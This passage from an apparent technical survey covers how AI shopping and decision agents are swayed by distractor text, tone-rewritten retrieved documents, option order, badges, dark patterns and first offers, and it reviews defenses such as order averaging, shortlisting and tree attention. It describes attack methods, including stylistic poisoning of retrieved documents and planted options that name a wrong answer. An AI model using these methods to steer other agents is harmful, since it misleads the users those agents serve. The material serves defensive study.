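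Other researchers would call such a sentence a distractor, meaning text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of unhelpful text to several tests. On one set of multi-step questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no added text, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with text written to resemble the question. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3% in the same three conditions. A language model wrote the related text, which didn't have to be true, so a true sentence might do less harm.

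The amount of extra text seems to matter less than how closely it resembles the answer. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested still solved four-step logic problems when the prompt contained 32 irrelevant rules. But in *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found that a single sentence similar to the correct one lowered accuracy. For one question, the answer was the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best from a college professor.

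Zhou and colleagues ran one smaller test without added sentences. On 50 questions from outside the test set, they changed only position and tone, and the agent chose wrongly on 19 (38%). With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The agent erred on 13 of the 25 questions with closely matching decoys and 6 of the other 25. That gap is weak evidence by itself (two-sided exact test, p ≈ 0.08), but it is in the same direction as the larger result on the 144 questions.

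The 38% figure is the best available evidence that an attacker can succeed without adding new facts. However, it combines the effect of moving a sentence, which doesn't change the sentence's meaning, with the effect of using "reportedly", which implies that the writer is unsure.

Tone can also do damage that accuracy figures don't show. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) rewrote one in five retrieved documents in either a very hesitant or a very confident tone. Hesitant documents barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy (84% to 83%), but the agent used about twice as much text to reach its answers because it kept checking. Confident documents lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a fact-checking task from 72% to 55%.

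An instruction detector flagged none of these documents, and paraphrasing didn't remove the hedging because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve doubt. However, some of the rewriting changed more than tone. One document called the records of a film director's birth date fragmentary, which is a factual claim that could be false.

### Whether the documents stayed true

The attack is supposed to leave every fact intact. To enforce this, the researchers had a model estimate the probability that a source passage supported each added sentence, and they required a score above 70%. By their own measure, this preserved the facts 97% of the time. When they raised the threshold to 90%, they measured no loss of facts, but the attack's success rate fell from 83.3% to 61.1%. The lower figure is the better estimate for documents that contain only true statements.

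Even that depends on how well the software detects changed facts, and the paper's worked example raises doubts. The question is which country is home to the stock exchange that lists the insurer AXA. The original text says the shares are listed in both New York and Paris, and the answer key accepts only the United States. After the edits, the text says the shares are "reportedly also associated with" the two exchanges, a weaker claim that still passed the check.

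The answer key is also out of date. AXA (2010) announced that its New York listing would end on March 26, 2010, while its ordinary shares were listed in Paris. The edited document led the agent to answer "France", which was correct but counted as an error. Two people who checked a random sample of 100 questions agreed that 97 had correct answers, so mistakes like this are probably too rare to explain the overall result. But the example shows that a question with two defensible answers makes an attack look more harmful than it is.

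### What normalization can damage

The 94.4% accuracy on clean documents comes from questions about who owns, makes or treats what. A single sentence usually contains such a fact, so shuffling the sentences leaves it intact. The figure may therefore understate the harm to texts that depend on order. In a contract, "this does not apply to existing customers" is meaningless without the clause before it, and a list of repair steps is useless when shuffled.

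Experiments on shuffling have had mixed results, apparently because shuffling does much less harm when a model has to find one fact than when it has to compare several statements. In *eTracer* (2026), a model looked for contradictions between a claim and a document, and shuffling the document's sentences lowered its F1 score by 21.1% in relative terms. But according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, the models that Hong and colleagues tested were better at finding a planted sentence when the surrounding text was shuffled. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found almost no loss when models had to extract an answer from written reasoning whose lines were out of order.

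Deleting words of doubt carries a different risk. The list of phrases to delete includes "preliminary evidence indicates", so "preliminary evidence indicates the drug helps" would become "the drug helps". A builder whose agent reads medical or financial documents should probably skip this step, because it contributed little to the defense and readers need those words.

The fifth step is harder to fix because it is both the most effective and the most destructive. It also changes "sole manufacturer" to "manufacturer", so an agent can no longer tell whether a buyer has another supplier. It protects the agent partly by removing distinctions that an attacker can abuse but an honest writer may need.

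One way to limit the damage is to keep the original document alongside the normalized one and have the agent choose its next search from each separately. If both lead to the same search, the emphasis made no difference. If they don't, either the presentation or the normalization changed the choice, and the agent can look for another source or ask the user. This doubles the amount the agent has to read, and nobody appears to have tested it.

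### Checking the link the agent relies on

A builder can also leave the document as it is and check the agent's inference. Hu and colleagues did this for their rumors. A small language model judged whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it plausible. Their program flagged a feed when its posts strongly promoted a claim but no single post established it. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary ones about the same events. When four models received this assessment along with the posts, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

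The check can also cast doubt on sound claims. Hu and colleagues assembled feeds in the same way for claims that were not rumors, and only 38.8% of those feeds contained a post that established the claim directly. A program that examines posts one at a time will classify a true conclusion as unsupported if it depends on combining facts from two posts.

Three-step questions suit this kind of check better, because each step needs only one link. Before the agent looks up how to reverse warfarin, a separate model would have to find a sentence stating that warfarin is the active ingredient of Pradaxa. The edited document contains no such sentence, however prominent warfarin is. Zhou and colleagues describe verification between steps as a stronger defense than their own, but they did not build it. Verification would not have settled the AXA question, because the text supports two exchanges. The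 agent should give the user both.

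## Making the choice independent of the order of the options

Even when all the records have the same format, the model has to receive them in some order, and that order can influence the choice when a request is too vague for a program to settle. A builder can prevent this by making sure the choice is the same in every order.

Most research on making choices independent of option order uses *decision models*, which return probabilities over listed options in one pass, without writing text. Agents use them for quick choices, such as which tool to call or which button to click. TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API are commercial examples. An ordinary language model can do the same if software puts a letter in front of each option and reads the probability of each letter as the next token.

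### How the order gets into the answer

Most language models compute each token's internal values from that token and the ones before it. If a prompt lists tools A, B and C in that order, the values for C reflect all three tools, while those for A reflect only A. If the list is reversed, the values for A reflect all three. The model also receives a number for each token's position, so the same description produces different values near the start of a list than near the end. If the model has to answer with a letter, it may also favor some letters regardless of which options they label.

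*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang et al., 2026) separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. An ordinary shuffle, which changes both, altered 11.9% of answers with the open model Gemma 4 12B and 20.0% with Qwen3-8B. Changing only the letters altered 9.1% and 14.0%. Moving the options but keeping each one's letter altered 12.0% and 22.7%, although a list whose letters run C, A, B is unusual and may itself confuse the model. Removing the letters would probably leave much of the order effect.

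The order of the options also affects models that don't read from left to right. Laya, a small open decision model, reads the whole prompt at once and gives each option a score. According to a comment in its code, the scores of five identical options differed by up to 3.59, which multiplies the odds of choosing one over another by about 36 before the model's final rescaling. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) traced the effect to the position numbers, because the part of Laya that compares the options has no other information about their order.

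The order of the lower-scoring options can affect which option a model chooses. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and had it score each option alone to identify the top three. They then shuffled only the other 17, so the top three kept their positions and letters. This changed 15.3% of the answers, about as many as shuffling only the top three (14.0%).

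### Order invariance and flip rates

*Order sensitivity* is the extent to which an answer changes when the same options appear in another order. A model with no order sensitivity is *order-invariant*. Let x be the request, a an option and π an order of the options. Order invariance then means that

p(a | x, π) = p(a | x, π′)

for every option and any two orders π and π′. A weaker version requires only that the most probable option stays the same. That is enough for an agent that always takes the top option, but not for one that asks the user whenever its top probability is below 80%.

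The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which reordering the options changes the option chosen. Researchers count these cases in different ways. Suppose a model picks tool A in three of four orders and tool B in the fourth. Khan and L would count the question as a flip, because at least one order changed the answer. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compare every pair of orders. The choice differs in three of the six pairs here, so the question's flip rate is 50%. Huang and colleagues compare the original order with a single shuffle, which would detect a flip here half the time on average. An auditor should check which method a vendor used before comparing flip rates.

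### Ten decision models in their worst order

Liu and colleagues at Cornell University tested eight open decision models, Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API in November 2026. They showed each question with n options in n different orders, so that each option appeared once in each position. Average accuracy is the mean over these orders. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

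On difficult knowledge questions with up to ten options, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. The loss grew with the number of options. In one test, the OpenAI Decisions API had to match a user's message to the right type of request. In the worst case, it kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four types to choose from, but only 44.2% with all 151. Its average accuracy with 151 types was 85.6%, but it was right in every tested order for only 37.8% of the messages.

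Part of that fall comes from the test, because the model had to be right in all four orders with four options and in all 151 orders with 151 options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be right in all four 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time. The API's flip rate between pairs of orders was 13.5% with 151 options. That rate is the better guide if the order varies by accident, but the worst-case figure matters more if a seller can try many orders and keep a favorable one.

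Longer lists increase order sensitivity. Huang and colleagues used one shuffle per question throughout, and Qwen3-8B's flip rate on banking questions still rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20. They attribute the increase to uncertainty. When the model scored each option alone, its top option had a probability below 90% in 7% of the questions with two options and 24% of those with 20. With 20 options, a shuffle changed more than a third of the answers when this separately scored probability was below 80%, but only 7% when it was at least 99.9%. When the model scored the full list together, the top option's probability averaged at least 93% in every group, so it didn't show which groups were more sensitive to order.

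Errors also accumulate over a task with many steps. Liu and colleagues used recorded web tasks in which the model had to pick the right page element at each step. In the worst case, Mammoth 27B, the most robust model in their earlier tests, kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. That is close to 0.888⁵, or 55%, the result expected if each step added the same risk. Eight of the ten models kept less than half by the fifth step. The test supplied the correct earlier actions at every step, so it doesn't measure the further harm done when a wrong click takes the agent to a different page.

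### Long lists and first offers

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) examined how the advantage of early options grows with list length. The researchers gave open models from four families between 5 and 160 options for tasks such as finding the right passage or diagnosis. As the list grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the top. The models also found the correct answer less often when the researchers moved it further down a long list.

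Prompt length doesn't fully explain this. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a short list raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.5 percentage points on the passage task and lowered it by 8.5 points on the diagnosis task. Attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each part of the prompt, were a poor predictor of which options it favored. Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options but still favored early ones.

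Two simple changes each improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. One was to split the options into small groups, choose a winner from each and compare the winners. The other was to ask again with the options shuffled and combine the answers. A builder who splits a shop's results into groups should assign the products at random, because otherwise the shop's ranking still determines which products compete.

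In some markets, the agent chooses before it has a list of options. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants deal with businesses. A business's place in the search results had a relatively modest effect, but every model strongly favored the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer 100% of the time in some conditions, and second and third offers often won only 0% to 7% of the time.

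A preference for the first offer to arrive rewards the fastest seller, whatever its price or quality. Shuffling the offers can't help, because the agent accepts one before the others arrive. A builder can instead collect offers until a fixed deadline and then show them to the model together.

### Shuffling the list or correcting for position

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options before each request. The model still favors certain positions, but sellers can no longer buy them. If a model picks the first of two identical products 60% of the time, shuffling gives each seller half the sales on average. Shuffling helps the user less, because a good option can still lose if it is put in a position the model disfavors, and the same request may get a different answer when repeated.

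Shuffling the options during training makes the model rely less on their position. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples and tested it on 951 questions. Its flip rate, counting any change as a flip, fell from 25.8% to 11.4% after training with the options in a fixed order, and to 7.2% after training with them shuffled. More than half of the improvement came from the extra training alone. In Teng and colleagues' experiments, shuffling a list once still changed about 6% of answers after three rounds of training on shuffled lists.

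*Prior correction* tries to measure the model's preference for each position and remove it. In one version, PriDe, the builder takes about 5% of the questions, asks each in several orders and averages the results, so that the effect of the options' content cancels out. Suppose the average probabilities for three positions are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the model returns 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 on a new question. Dividing each probability by the average for its position gives 0.90, 1.17 and 1.00, so the corrected choice is the second option instead of the first.

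PriDe makes the same correction for every question, so it can't help when the model favors the first position on one question and the last on another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it slightly increased order sensitivity, especially on small sets of questions, where the estimated preferences were noisy. The tests probably put PriDe at a disadvantage, because the researchers had trained the model with correct answers spread evenly over all positions, which would have left little general preference to remove. They also applied PriDe to positions, although its inventors designed it for answer letters.

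### Why cyclic averaging can still depend on the starting order

A *cyclic shift* moves the first option to the end of the list. Repeating the shift on ABC gives BCA and then CAB, and across these three listings each option takes each place once. Cyclic averaging runs the model on every listing and averages each option's score, usually the logarithm of its probability. If being listed first adds the same bonus to any option's score, each option gets that bonus once, so it doesn't favor any of them.

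The average can still depend on the starting order when an option's score depends on its neighbors. Take an invented example in which A scores 2.0, B scores 1.7 and C scores 1.0. B gains 0.6 whenever it comes directly after A, perhaps because A makes it look cheap. Three options have six possible orders, which fall into two groups of cyclic shifts:

| Starting order | Listings averaged | A | B | C | Choice |
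|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BCA, CAB | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | B |
| A, C, B | ACB, CBA, BAC | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | A |

In the first group, B comes directly after A in ABC and CAB, so its average is (2.3 + 1.7 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.1. In the second group, B never comes directly after A. Whoever sets the starting order therefore decides the choice, even though every option has appeared in every position.

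The possible orders of K options form (K − 1)! groups, each made up of rotations of the same order. That is two groups for three options and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for 20, and cyclic averaging uses only one of them. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, tested five open models on five sets of questions. Shuffling the options changed 7.9% to 59.7% of answers when each answer came from a single listing, and 1.4% to 39.4% after cyclic averaging with a prior correction.

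Sorting the options by their text before asking the model makes its choice independent of their starting order, because the model always sees the same list. But the sorting rule is arbitrary and can affect the answer. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of answers changed for one of their trained models and 8.5% for the other. Alphabetical sorting also lets sellers influence their place in the list by changing their names.

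### How IJev moves between groups

Zhang's method, IJev, starts from an order based on the model's own judgment and averages over several groups:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each option alone, and a program sorts the options by these scores.
2. The program takes the cyclic average for that order, corrected for the model's preference for certain places.
3. It sorts the options by the result and takes the cyclic average for the new order.
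4. It repeats step 3 for up to 20 rounds in total and averages the probabilities from all of them.

None of these steps uses the order in which the options arrived, so the result can't depend on it.

Without the correction for places, the first sort in the example above gives A, B, C. The cyclic average then puts B ahead, with a probability of 45% to A's 40%, so the next order is B, A, C, which belongs to the other group. That group puts A ahead, with 47% to B's 35%, so the program returns to A, B, C and keeps alternating. Over 20 rounds, the averages are 44% for A and 40% for B, so the program chooses A whatever the starting order.

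IJev can cover every possible order of three options, but with 20 options it covers at most 20 of the 10¹⁷ groups, so some position bias can remain even though the input order no longer matters. It is also slow, because 20 rounds of 20 shifts require 400 readings of the list, plus 20 yes-or-no questions. With Qwen3-8B on banking questions, one decision took 12 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a single cyclic average and 0.03 seconds for a single reading.

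With this extra computation, IJev brings the flip rate to zero. Zhang proved this for models that always give the same output for the same prompt, and did not repeat the 20-round runs with shuffled options. IJev's average accuracy was 0 to 1.8 points higher than cyclic averaging's, depending on the model, and its probabilities matched the model's actual accuracy better. A builder who needs only the top option gains little from IJev, because a method that uses less computation can also bring the flip rate to zero.

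### Scoring options separately

A model given only one option at a time can't be influenced by the order of the options, but it also can't compare them. How much this reduces accuracy depends on what else the model is given with each option.

In one version that Liu and colleagues tested, the model processes each option without seeing the question, and a final step matches the options to the question. This lets a company store the results for a fixed list of tools and reuse them. However, this version got only 44.4% correct on questions that ask which option is *not* true, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

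Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 has the model judge whether each option is correct, given only the question and that option, and processes all the options in a single pass. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 79.5% with Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for the same models trained to read the whole list. Shuffling the options never changed its answers. Without fine-tuning, Prism-1 answered only about 30% of questions correctly.

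Scoring each option separately suits questions about a single option, such as whether a tool can send an email. Requests that depend on comparing options, such as "the lightest of these", need another method, and a program can answer many of them if the options have records in the same format.

### Making a shortlist first

Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, uses separate scores only to rule options out. It keeps the smallest group of top options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then ranks these options by score and compares them in every cyclic shift of that ranking. Neither the shortlist nor the ranking depends on the original order of the options.

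Runoff takes little compute when the shortlist is short. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model processes each of the 20 options on its own and then four listings of the four shortlisted options, for a total of 36 option descriptions. A full cyclic average takes 20 × 20 = 400. In practice, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per banking question instead of 308.

On two open models, shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers, compared with 18.6% of answers from a single listing and 9.3% from cyclic averaging. Runoff was about as accurate as cyclic averaging when there were 20 options. It was 1.5 to 3.1 points less accurate on knowledge questions that required reasoning, because the shortlist more often left out the right answer.

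Runoff also helped an agent that operates a computer by choosing every action from a list, though the gains were small in absolute terms. With one model, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks, up from 21 without Runoff. With a smaller model, it solved 14, up from 9.

### Tree attention

In a model that uses *tree attention*, each option is a separate branch from the same request. The attention mask lets each option's tokens attend to the request and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. Every branch also starts at the same position number. A final token then attends to the request and all the branches, and the model scores each option by comparing this token's representation with that of the last token in the option's branch. Because the options have no order inside the model, one pass is enough to make a choice that doesn't depend on their order.

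Khan and L found a similar, unused layout in Laya's code. Training with it cut the flip rate to 0.5%, compared with 7.2% for training on shuffled lists.

Liu and colleagues found that tree attention barely reduced accuracy when they trained a model with it, and reduced it by 1.1 points over seven sets of questions when they applied it to an already trained model. Other trained models may lose much more accuracy. When Teng and colleagues applied a version to two general-purpose models without training them to use it, the models answered only 48.1% and 50.9% of questions correctly. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned to score each option at its own last token, which probably made the change easier. Anyone who adds tree attention to an existing model should therefore measure its accuracy again.

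### The remedies on one model

Liu and colleagues applied all of these remedies except IJev and Prism-1 to the same small model, based on Qwen3-1.7B. The accuracy and flip rates below are averages over three question sets from outside the model's training data, with 4, up to 10, and 60 options per question. K is the number of options. The last column comes from a separate speed test.

| Remedy | Readings per choice | Average accuracy | Right in every tested order | Flip rate | Median time, 151 options |
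|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59.5% | 47.1% | 17.7% | 41 ms |
| Training on shuffled lists (two rounds) | 1 | 58.7% | 46.9% | 16.7% | not timed |
| PriDe | 1 + (K − 1)/20 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | not timed |
| Average over 8 random orders | 8 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 6.8% | 268 ms |
| Cyclic averaging | K | 60.5% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 4,785 ms |
| Separate scoring, without the question | K + 1 short texts | 48.8% | 48.8% | 0% | 170 ms |
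| Shortlist, then compare | 1 + shortlist length | 60.3% | 60.3% | 0% | 2,768 ms |
| Tree attention, trained | 1 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0% | 44 ms |

Eight random orders did slightly better than cyclic averaging, which used up to 60 readings. Random orders change which options appear next to each other, while cyclic shifts mostly keep the same neighbors. A few random orders are therefore a reasonable start for a builder who can't change the model.

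Shortlisting was much slower here than in Huang and colleagues' tests. This small model's uncertainty was so high that the shortlist kept about 97 of the 151 options on average. A builder should measure the shortlist's length on real requests before relying on the method to save time.

An order-invariant model can still be wrong. Tree attention gave the same answer in every order, but 41% of those answers were incorrect.

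### Closed models and open weights

Shuffling, averaging over orders, PriDe, shortlisting and IJev change only what the builder sends to the model and how a program combines the replies, so they can work through a closed model's interface, without access to its weights (the numbers that define the model). Most need the interface to return a probability for every option, as decision models do. If a chat model returns only its choice, the builder can still shuffle the options or take a majority vote over several orders.

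Huang and colleagues tested Runoff through three closed interfaces:

| Model | Flip rate alone | With cyclic averaging | With Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |

The remaining flips occurred because Jev and Mercury Decide can return different probabilities for the same request. No wrapper can fully remove this variation. IJev should also work through an interface that returns probabilities, but Zhang tested it only on open models.

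Tree attention and Prism-1 require the model's weights and control over how it processes the prompt. Training on shuffled lists requires the weights or a fine-tuning service from the model's provider. A company that runs its own open model can use any of the three methods. Tree attention had the best balance of speed and stability in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### What order invariance leaves untouched

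A badge or boast stays with its option when the order changes. Suppose the seller of B, in the example with three options, adds a superlative that raises B's score by 0.6 in every position. Even without any effect from neighbors, B scores 2.3 and beats A in all six orders. The agent then has a flip rate of zero but makes the wrong choice every time. Averaging over orders doesn't help, because every listing contains the boast. The builder has to remove it before the model sees the options.

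One option's text can also change how the model judges the others. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named a wrong option as the correct answer. In the worst wording and position, this redirected 10.0% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's to the named option, even with cyclic averaging. With the untrained version of tree attention, the figures were 54.8% and 31.4%. That version keeps the options apart at first, but the token that gives the answer draws on all of them. Liu and colleagues' version has a similar final token, and they did not test it against such text.

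The added option never redirected Prism-1, because an option's text cannot affect another option's score. The text can still raise its own option's score, so Prism-1 offers no protection against options that simply praise themselves.

Prism-1 also can't detect when a seller lists the same product twice. If A, B and C score 2.0, 1.7 and 1.0, A's probability is 47%. Adding an identical copy of B leaves A in first place but lowers its probability to 35%. An agent that buys only when its top probability is above 40% would then stop and ask the user. Merging duplicates before the choice avoids this.

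## What instructions, stated preferences and more reasoning change

Canonicalization, normalization and averaging over orders all change what the model reads. A builder can't always change the input, such as when the agent browses live pages through another company's software. It is easier to leave the input alone and tell the agent to ignore a cue, tell it what the user wants, or let it reason for longer. A company that controls the model's weights can also train it to resist cues.

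### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues reran their randomized shop pages in September 2025 with two longer prompts. One told the models to ignore a product's position and judge only by its title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". The other added the sentence "The user is price sensitive."

The table converts the coefficients from these runs into chances of being chosen. The top-row figures give the share of choices that went to the top row when all eight products are identical, so 50% would mean that the row had no effect. The other figures give the chance for a product that started at 10%, after it gained the "Overall Pick" badge or after a 10% price cut.

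| Model and change | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 77.7% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" | 23.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 10% price cut | 11.8% | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 74.6% | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1, "Overall Pick" | 19.6% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% price cut | 11.6% | 11.8% | 22.7% |
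| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 65.9% | 60.3% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" | 49.6% | 32.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% price cut | 12.0% | 12.1% | 18.2% |

The instruction to ignore position helped most with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose top-row coefficient fell from 0.659 to 0.420. But the best position on the page, third in the top row, kept nearly all of its advantage. With identical products, Gemini would choose the product there 21.4% of the time without the instruction and 20.4% with it. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change in position effects for the other two models. Their figures suggest a small change for Claude Sonnet 4, whose top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

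On the data list, the instruction to ignore position may have backfired. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients imply that it would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time under the default prompt and 35% with the instruction. Its preference for the first position over the last weakened slightly, but its preference for the positions in between over the last weakened more.

Oddly, the instruction reduced the effect of the badge more than the effect of position. On the list, "Overall Pick" raised an option's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 58% under the default prompt, but only to 33% with the instruction. The words "perhaps tags" may have led the models to treat badges as optional evidence.

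Longer warnings help somewhat more. Cuvin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three other agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average. A separate model that inspected each page and pointed out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6%. The separate model helped most against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see, but it countered misdirection less well than the general warning did.

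### Telling the agent that the user is price sensitive

The sentence about price had a much larger effect than the instruction about position. With both in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the "Overall Pick" badge fell from 2.183 under the default prompt to 0.285, and its price coefficient went from −1.957 to −6.612. The badge had almost no effect on the other two models. With Gemini, on the data list, the badge still raised a 10% chance of being chosen to 22%. No test used the price sentence alone, so part of the change may be due to the position instruction.

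The cues' price equivalents also fell, largely because the models became more sensitive to price. With Claude Sonnet 4 under the default prompt, a place in the top row offset a price increase of about 105%. The greater price sensitivity alone would have reduced this to 25%, but the effect of the top row also halved, which brought it down to 11%.

A cue with a low price equivalent can still decide a model's choice when prices are equal. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Claude Sonnet chose headphones "recommended by audio experts" in at least 75% of trials when both products cost the same, but the recommendation was worth a price increase of only 1.6%. GPT-4o chose the product with a strong best-seller claim in all 144 trials at equal prices, and the claim was worth a price increase of 12.9%. A seller who matches a rival's price can therefore win the sale with one sentence, even if the agent is very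 sensitive to price. A builder who tests a price instruction should include options that cost the same.

The price sentence also reduced the weight the models gave to quality. Suppose one stapler costs $10 and has 4.5 stars, and an otherwise identical one costs $11 and has 4.7. Gemini's coefficients imply that it would choose the better-rated stapler 72% of the time under the default prompt but 42% with the price sentence. That is an improvement for someone on a tight budget, but other users may get a worse stapler to save a dollar.

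### Real and invented preferences

Cherep and colleagues found an even stronger trade-off in ABxLab, their two-product shop. They gave six models short user profiles that raised or lowered the importance of price, ratings or expert recommendations. The sentence "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts" nearly removed the effect of the added sales sentences and occasionally reversed it, while price and ratings still influenced the models' choices.

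With the opposite profile, which described a user who highly values expert recommendations, the models chose the promoted product almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings. The researchers compare the profiles to switches because a stated preference largely replaced the other considerations instead of adding to them. A person who values expert advice, by contrast, usually still cares what a product costs.

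A real preference helps because the agent no longer has to guess what matters to the user. If the user distrusts experts, an agent that ignores expert recommendations is doing what the user wants. The agent may still give the preference too much weight, but at least the error is in the direction the user prefers.

If a builder invented the same distrust to defend against fake endorsements, the agent would disregard real ones too. For a child's car seat, a recommendation based on independent crash tests may be the most useful fact on the page, and the user would never learn why the agent ignored it. It would be more honest to tell the agent that endorsements on the page are unverified and that it should check them with the issuer. The ABxLab profiles did not include such an instruction, so a builder would have to test how well it works.

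Even a real preference can give sellers a new way to influence the agent. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that shopping agents prompted to value frugality looked for discount badges and stopped searching once they found an item they could justify. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page showed one as marked down from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one as the better value.

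A builder can reduce this risk by stating the preference as a criterion the agent can compare across options. With "Choose the lowest total price at checkout", a discount badge is less likely to sway the agent than with "the user is frugal". An agent whose user values expert advice also needs a way to verify it, since anyone who can edit a listing can claim an expert's approval.

### More reasoning

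Builders can set how much many current models reason before acting. Halimeh and colleagues tested whether more reasoning protects agents from two kinds of nudge. An *automatic* nudge works without the chooser thinking about it. In this test, the shop preselected one product. A *reflective* nudge gives the chooser something to consider, in this case a label stating that the product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

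The researchers ran 3,600 agents in their simulated grocery shop, 600 for each of six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of the agents had reasoning turned off, and half had it set to high. Each agent saw the preselected products, the satisfaction labels or neither, and chose one of two products in each of six categories. The researchers randomized the layout and promoted each product to half of the agents, so if a nudge had no effect, agents would choose the promoted product 50% of the time.

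With high reasoning, agents kept the preselected product in 86% of choices, down from 92% (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.62). But they followed the satisfaction label in 98% of choices, up from 96% (odds ratio 1.71, 95% interval 1.26 to 2.20). The researchers conclude that extra reasoning can make agents more susceptible to reflective nudges.

The averages combine models that responded very differently. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning lowered the preselected product's share from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any effect. With GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning raised the labeled product's share from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labeled product every time at both reasoning settings, so more reasoning could not have increased its response.

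Following the satisfaction label isn't clearly a mistake. High customer satisfaction is evidence of a carton of milk's quality if the label is true, whereas preselection is not. An agent that reads more carefully should give the label more weight when it has little other information. The danger is that the agent can't tell a true label from a false one, and more reasoning about the same page doesn't provide the missing evidence.

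An older experiment also shows that following a nudge can help. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose a basket of prizes and could pay to see what was inside. The default was the basket with the most prizes, which was often a good choice. Offering this default raised GPT-4o mini's average earnings from 143 to 180 points, and people's from 161 to 175. Prompting the models to reason step by step changed some choices but did not remove their sensitivity to nudges.

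When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. This seems to be stronger evidence that reasoning does harm, but the share of tasks the agent completed also rose, from 16.4% to 26.9%. With the small budget, nearly half of the attempts ended with neither a completed task nor a successful dark pattern, probably because the agent got lost.

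If few attempts counted as both, the dark pattern succeeded in about 70% of the remaining attempts with the small budget and 73% with the large one. Most of the apparent increase could therefore come from agents getting far enough to encounter the pattern. OpenAI's o3 was about equally susceptible at every reasoning level, so more reasoning did not protect either model.

The evidence on whether more reasoning reduces position effects is mixed. Wadi and Ma found position effects on the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measured how the order of the possible scores affected models that grade text. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of stories, its measure of position bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort.

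More reasoning has no consistent effect on other kinds of choice either. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that it reduced the influence of Claude Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's own values on their recommendations. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found no detectable effect of reasoning effort on Claude Opus 5's choices in 18 dilemmas, although the model did reason more often at higher settings. A builder should treat the reasoning setting as part of the agent's configuration and measure how it changes the influence of each cue.

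### Training against cues

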